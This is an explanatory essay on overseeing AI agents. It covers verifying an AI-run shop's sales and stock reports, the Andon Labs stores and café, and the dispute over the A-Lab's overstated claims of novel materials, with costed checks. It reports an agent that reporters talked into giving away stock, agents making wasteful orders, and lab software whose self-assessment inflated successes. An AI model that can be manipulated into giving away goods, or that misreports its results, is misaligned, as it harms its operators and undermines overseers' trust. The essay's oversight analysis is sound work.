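| The agent gave away 20 items and recorded them as sold | 320 | $800 | 240 |
| Customers paid for 20 items into an account that doesn't exist | 320 | $800 | 240 |
| Someone stole 20 items | 300 | $880 | 240 |
| The supplier sent 20 items too few | 300 | $880 | 220 |

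Gifts and misdirected payments look the same in all three records, so the overseer has to ask customers. The card processor's list doesn't include the customers in question, since their money never reached the processor, so the overseer should also pick some names from the company's copy of the shop's Slack conversations.

Saporiti's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving stock away. Customers who get free goods this way have little reason to report it, but the empty shelves and missing payments would still show that something was wrong.

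Some checks don't require a visit to the shop. According to Claudius's instructions, a slot in the machine holds about 10 items and the storeroom holds about 30 of each product. A shop with 20 products and one slot for each can therefore hold about 800 items, so a report of 1,000 in stock is almost certainly false.

A shop can also pass every check while losing money. If the agent buys ten metal cubes for $60 each and sells them for $50 each, it can truthfully report $500 of extra sales, and the processor, the supplier and the customers will all confirm the report. But the shop has lost $100. The overseer should also calculate the shop's net value each week, as cash plus stock at cost minus debts.

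In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and also restocked and inspected the shop. This was convenient for an experiment, but a real overseer would want the delivery records and the stock counts to come from different companies. In the second phase, Claudius couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to approve each purchase, which is a useful safeguard because it works before any money is spent.

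### Larger shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). One early mistake was ordering too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

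At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

These were bad decisions, not false reports. The supplier's statement would match Mona's order for 120 eggs, and a stock count would find the eggs. Only someone who knew the kitchen could see the problem, so an overseer should ask the staff open questions as well as send people to count.

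The staff may not always feel free to answer. Luna advertised the jobs at Andon Market and interviewed the applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. An employee who thinks the agent controls their hours has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. The overseer should give staff a way to report problems without the agent seeing their reports, and should not let the agent decide who is dismissed.

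### How X-rays identify a powder

A laboratory run by software raised a harder problem. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software chose the recipes, interpreted the measurements and decided what to try next.

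The measurement was X-ray diffraction. In a crystal, atoms form layers at regular distances. X-rays bounce off every layer, and at most angles the reflections cancel one another out. They reinforce one another, producing a peak, only when

2 × d × sin θ = λ

where d is the distance over which the layers repeat, λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and θ is the angle at which they hit the layers. Instruments usually record 2θ, the angle by which the beam changes direction. With a common wavelength of 0.154 nanometres and layers that repeat every 0.420 nanometres, sin θ is 0.183, so the peak appears at about 21.1°.

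A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a pattern of peaks at different angles and heights. Chemists identify a material by comparing its pattern with those of known materials. But two materials can have nearly the same pattern, and a mixture produces overlapping patterns.

The A-Lab dispute was largely about whether the atoms in a crystal are ordered. One of the lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted crystal, each metal occupies its own positions, so neighbouring layers differ and the diffraction pattern includes a peak at 21.1°. If the two metals share the same positions at random, neighbouring layers are the same on average, their reflections cancel out and the peak disappears. Chemists have studied the random version for many years, so the peak shows whether the material is new.

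### How the A-Lab judged its own results

For each target, the A-Lab's developers trained a neural network on simulated X-ray patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. The network estimated which of these compounds a sample contained. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until the pattern it predicts is as close as possible to the measured one. The developers had trained this program by reinforcement learning to make the difference between the two patterns small. The A-Lab counted a sample as a success if the target seemed to make up more than half of it.

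This procedure rewards a close fit, but other materials could fit just as well. The A-Lab also tried about six recipes per target and needed only one to succeed. If the software wrongly identified the target in 5% of failed attempts, and these errors were independent, six failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 26% of the time.

The developers gave the software a narrower question than the one they claimed to answer in their paper. The software had no stake in the result and didn't tamper with anything.

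### The re-analysis

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full re-analysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab's developers had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, and concluded that none was new.

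In the A-Lab's data, 36 of the 43 compounds were in the "success" category, and Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of those. In 18 cases the fit was very poor, often with large peaks unexplained. In 24 cases there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed. In eight cases the A-Lab's developers had fitted a different structure from the predicted one, and three compounds were already in the standard database of crystals. Some compounds had more than one of these problems.

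Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the argument works. The measured pattern had no peak at 21.1°, so the metals weren't ordered. The spacing also matched a random mixture. Magnesium oxide repeats every 0.4214 nanometres and nickel oxide every 0.4172, so a mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should repeat every

0.75 × 0.4214 + 0.25 × 0.4172 ≈ 0.4203 nanometres

which is what the A-Lab's own file gave. The robots had combined the right ingredients in the right proportions and made a familiar material.

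For other targets, the available measurements could not show whether the atoms were ordered. A compound of magnesium, vanadium and copper should produce an extra peak at 9.3° if its atoms are ordered, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Another target contained tin and antimony, whose atoms have almost the same number of electrons. Because X-rays scatter off electrons, the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns.

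Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and that other chemists had already reported all three. They didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from published graphs, and they say their alternative fits aren't definitive. But they didn't have to prove what each powder was, because a claim of discovery fails if known materials explain the evidence equally well.

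### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He offered more data that he said confirmed the results, including evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. This evidence supports the claim that the robots had mixed the powders correctly, but an ordered crystal and a disordered one can have the same ingredients. Ceder also accepted that a human could do a better refinement, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve (Chemistry World).

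In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. Reviewers also assessed this work.

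The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), no longer has the word "novel" in its title. It counts a target as made whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered. This explains much of the difference between 36 successes and three, because a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides is a success under this definition, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The two groups still disagree about compounds for which the critics found a poor fit or a different explanation, and only new measurements could settle some of these cases.

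The A-Lab probably made many of the compositions it was asked for, but the claim that it discovered 41 materials didn't hold up. Novelty could sometimes be checked without X-rays. The original paper said that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them, which a more thorough literature search could have found.

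*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a 2026 review, repeats the old claim that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds with a success rate of 71%. Even a copy of the corrected article in a public archive has the old claim in its one-sentence summary. An overseer who withdraws a claim should therefore also tell everyone who has relied on it.

In the shop, an overseer could settle most questions by asking whoever held the record. In the laboratory, the two sides mostly accepted the same X-ray patterns but disagreed about what they meant. A genuine physical measurement settles little if only the agent, or software tuned to the agent's goal, interprets it. The overseer needs someone else to interpret the raw measurement and try explanations in which the claim is false.

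### How newer laboratories check their results

In some later laboratories, it is easier to tell whether a synthesis succeeded. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes MINERVA, which makes, purifies and measures seven materials automatically. Purifying a sample before measuring it leaves fewer overlapping patterns to separate. The system in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) aims to make particles that produce a chosen X-ray pattern. Measuring the pattern therefore shows directly whether the system succeeded, though particles with a different structure might produce the same pattern.

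In the November 2025 talk *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt said that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. The example was TaCr₂O₆. Microsoft's MatterGen model had proposed it as a new compound, but it turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

Such mistakes can also spread. Helix (2026) explains that researchers add successfully made crystals to the open databases used to train the next prediction models. If somebody adds a misidentified crystal, later models will learn from the error, much as an overseer who calibrates on false reports learns the wrong relation.

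An overseer of a laboratory like the A-Lab could use the following checks:

| Check | What it can establish | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature for the same elements in similar proportions | Whether someone has already made the material | Databases are incomplete, especially for disordered materials |
| Before the experiment, list the known materials that could form and the peak that would rule out each | Whether the planned scan can answer the question | Nobody can list a material they haven't thought of |
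| Have an outside chemist fit the raw data with and without the target | Whether known materials explain the pattern equally well | Some patterns are nearly identical |
| Measure the chemical composition with another instrument | Whether the right elements are there | Gives only an average if the sample is a mixture |
| Use neutrons instead of X-rays | The order of some atoms that X-rays can't tell apart | Few laboratories have a neutron source |

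The list of peaks would have revealed in advance that a scan starting at 10° couldn't detect a peak at 9.3°.

The overseer should also test the software with samples whose identity is known. Someone outside the laboratory could prepare 20 known disordered materials and label each with the name of its ordered version. If the software reports the ordered version for 15 of the 20, the overseer should put little trust in its other reports of ordered materials. The A-Lab can handle 100 to 200 samples a day, according to Berkeley Lab, so this test would use at most a fifth of one day's capacity.

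### What checking costs

The four checks on the shop cost $60 a week. The shop bought the 220 items for $550 and sold them for $880, which leaves $330 before wages and rent. The checks would take 18% of that. It would be cheaper to get the processor's and supplier's records every week but count stock and message customers in only one randomly chosen week out of four. This would cost $10 + $50 / 4 = $22.50 a week on average, or about 7% of the $330. Counting less often does little harm because missing stock adds up. If someone steals 20 items a week, a count after four weeks will find 80 missing.

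For the laboratory, suppose an outside chemist charges $400 for half a day's work on each compound and a composition measurement costs $200. These are rough guesses. Checking all 41 compounds would cost $24,600 and take one chemist about four working weeks, longer than the A-Lab took to make them. The chemist could still keep up better than the lab's daily output suggests, because only claimed discoveries need this check, not every sample.

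How much a check is worth depends on what people would do with the claim. If another group would spend $20,000 trying to build a battery from a supposedly new material, a $600 check that would reveal the error is worthwhile whenever the chance that the claim is false exceeds 3%. A neutron measurement might cost $5,000, which would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 25%, so the overseer should save it for compounds that pass the cheaper checks but that X-rays can't distinguish from known ones. If nobody plans to use the material, the overseer can record the claim as unverified.

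The shop's overseer can hire almost anyone to count cans, but few people can judge a difficult X-ray pattern. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry that young scientists who train in automated laboratories won't learn when to distrust a result. A laboratory that relies on outside chemists may therefore have to pay some of them to keep making and measuring materials by hand.
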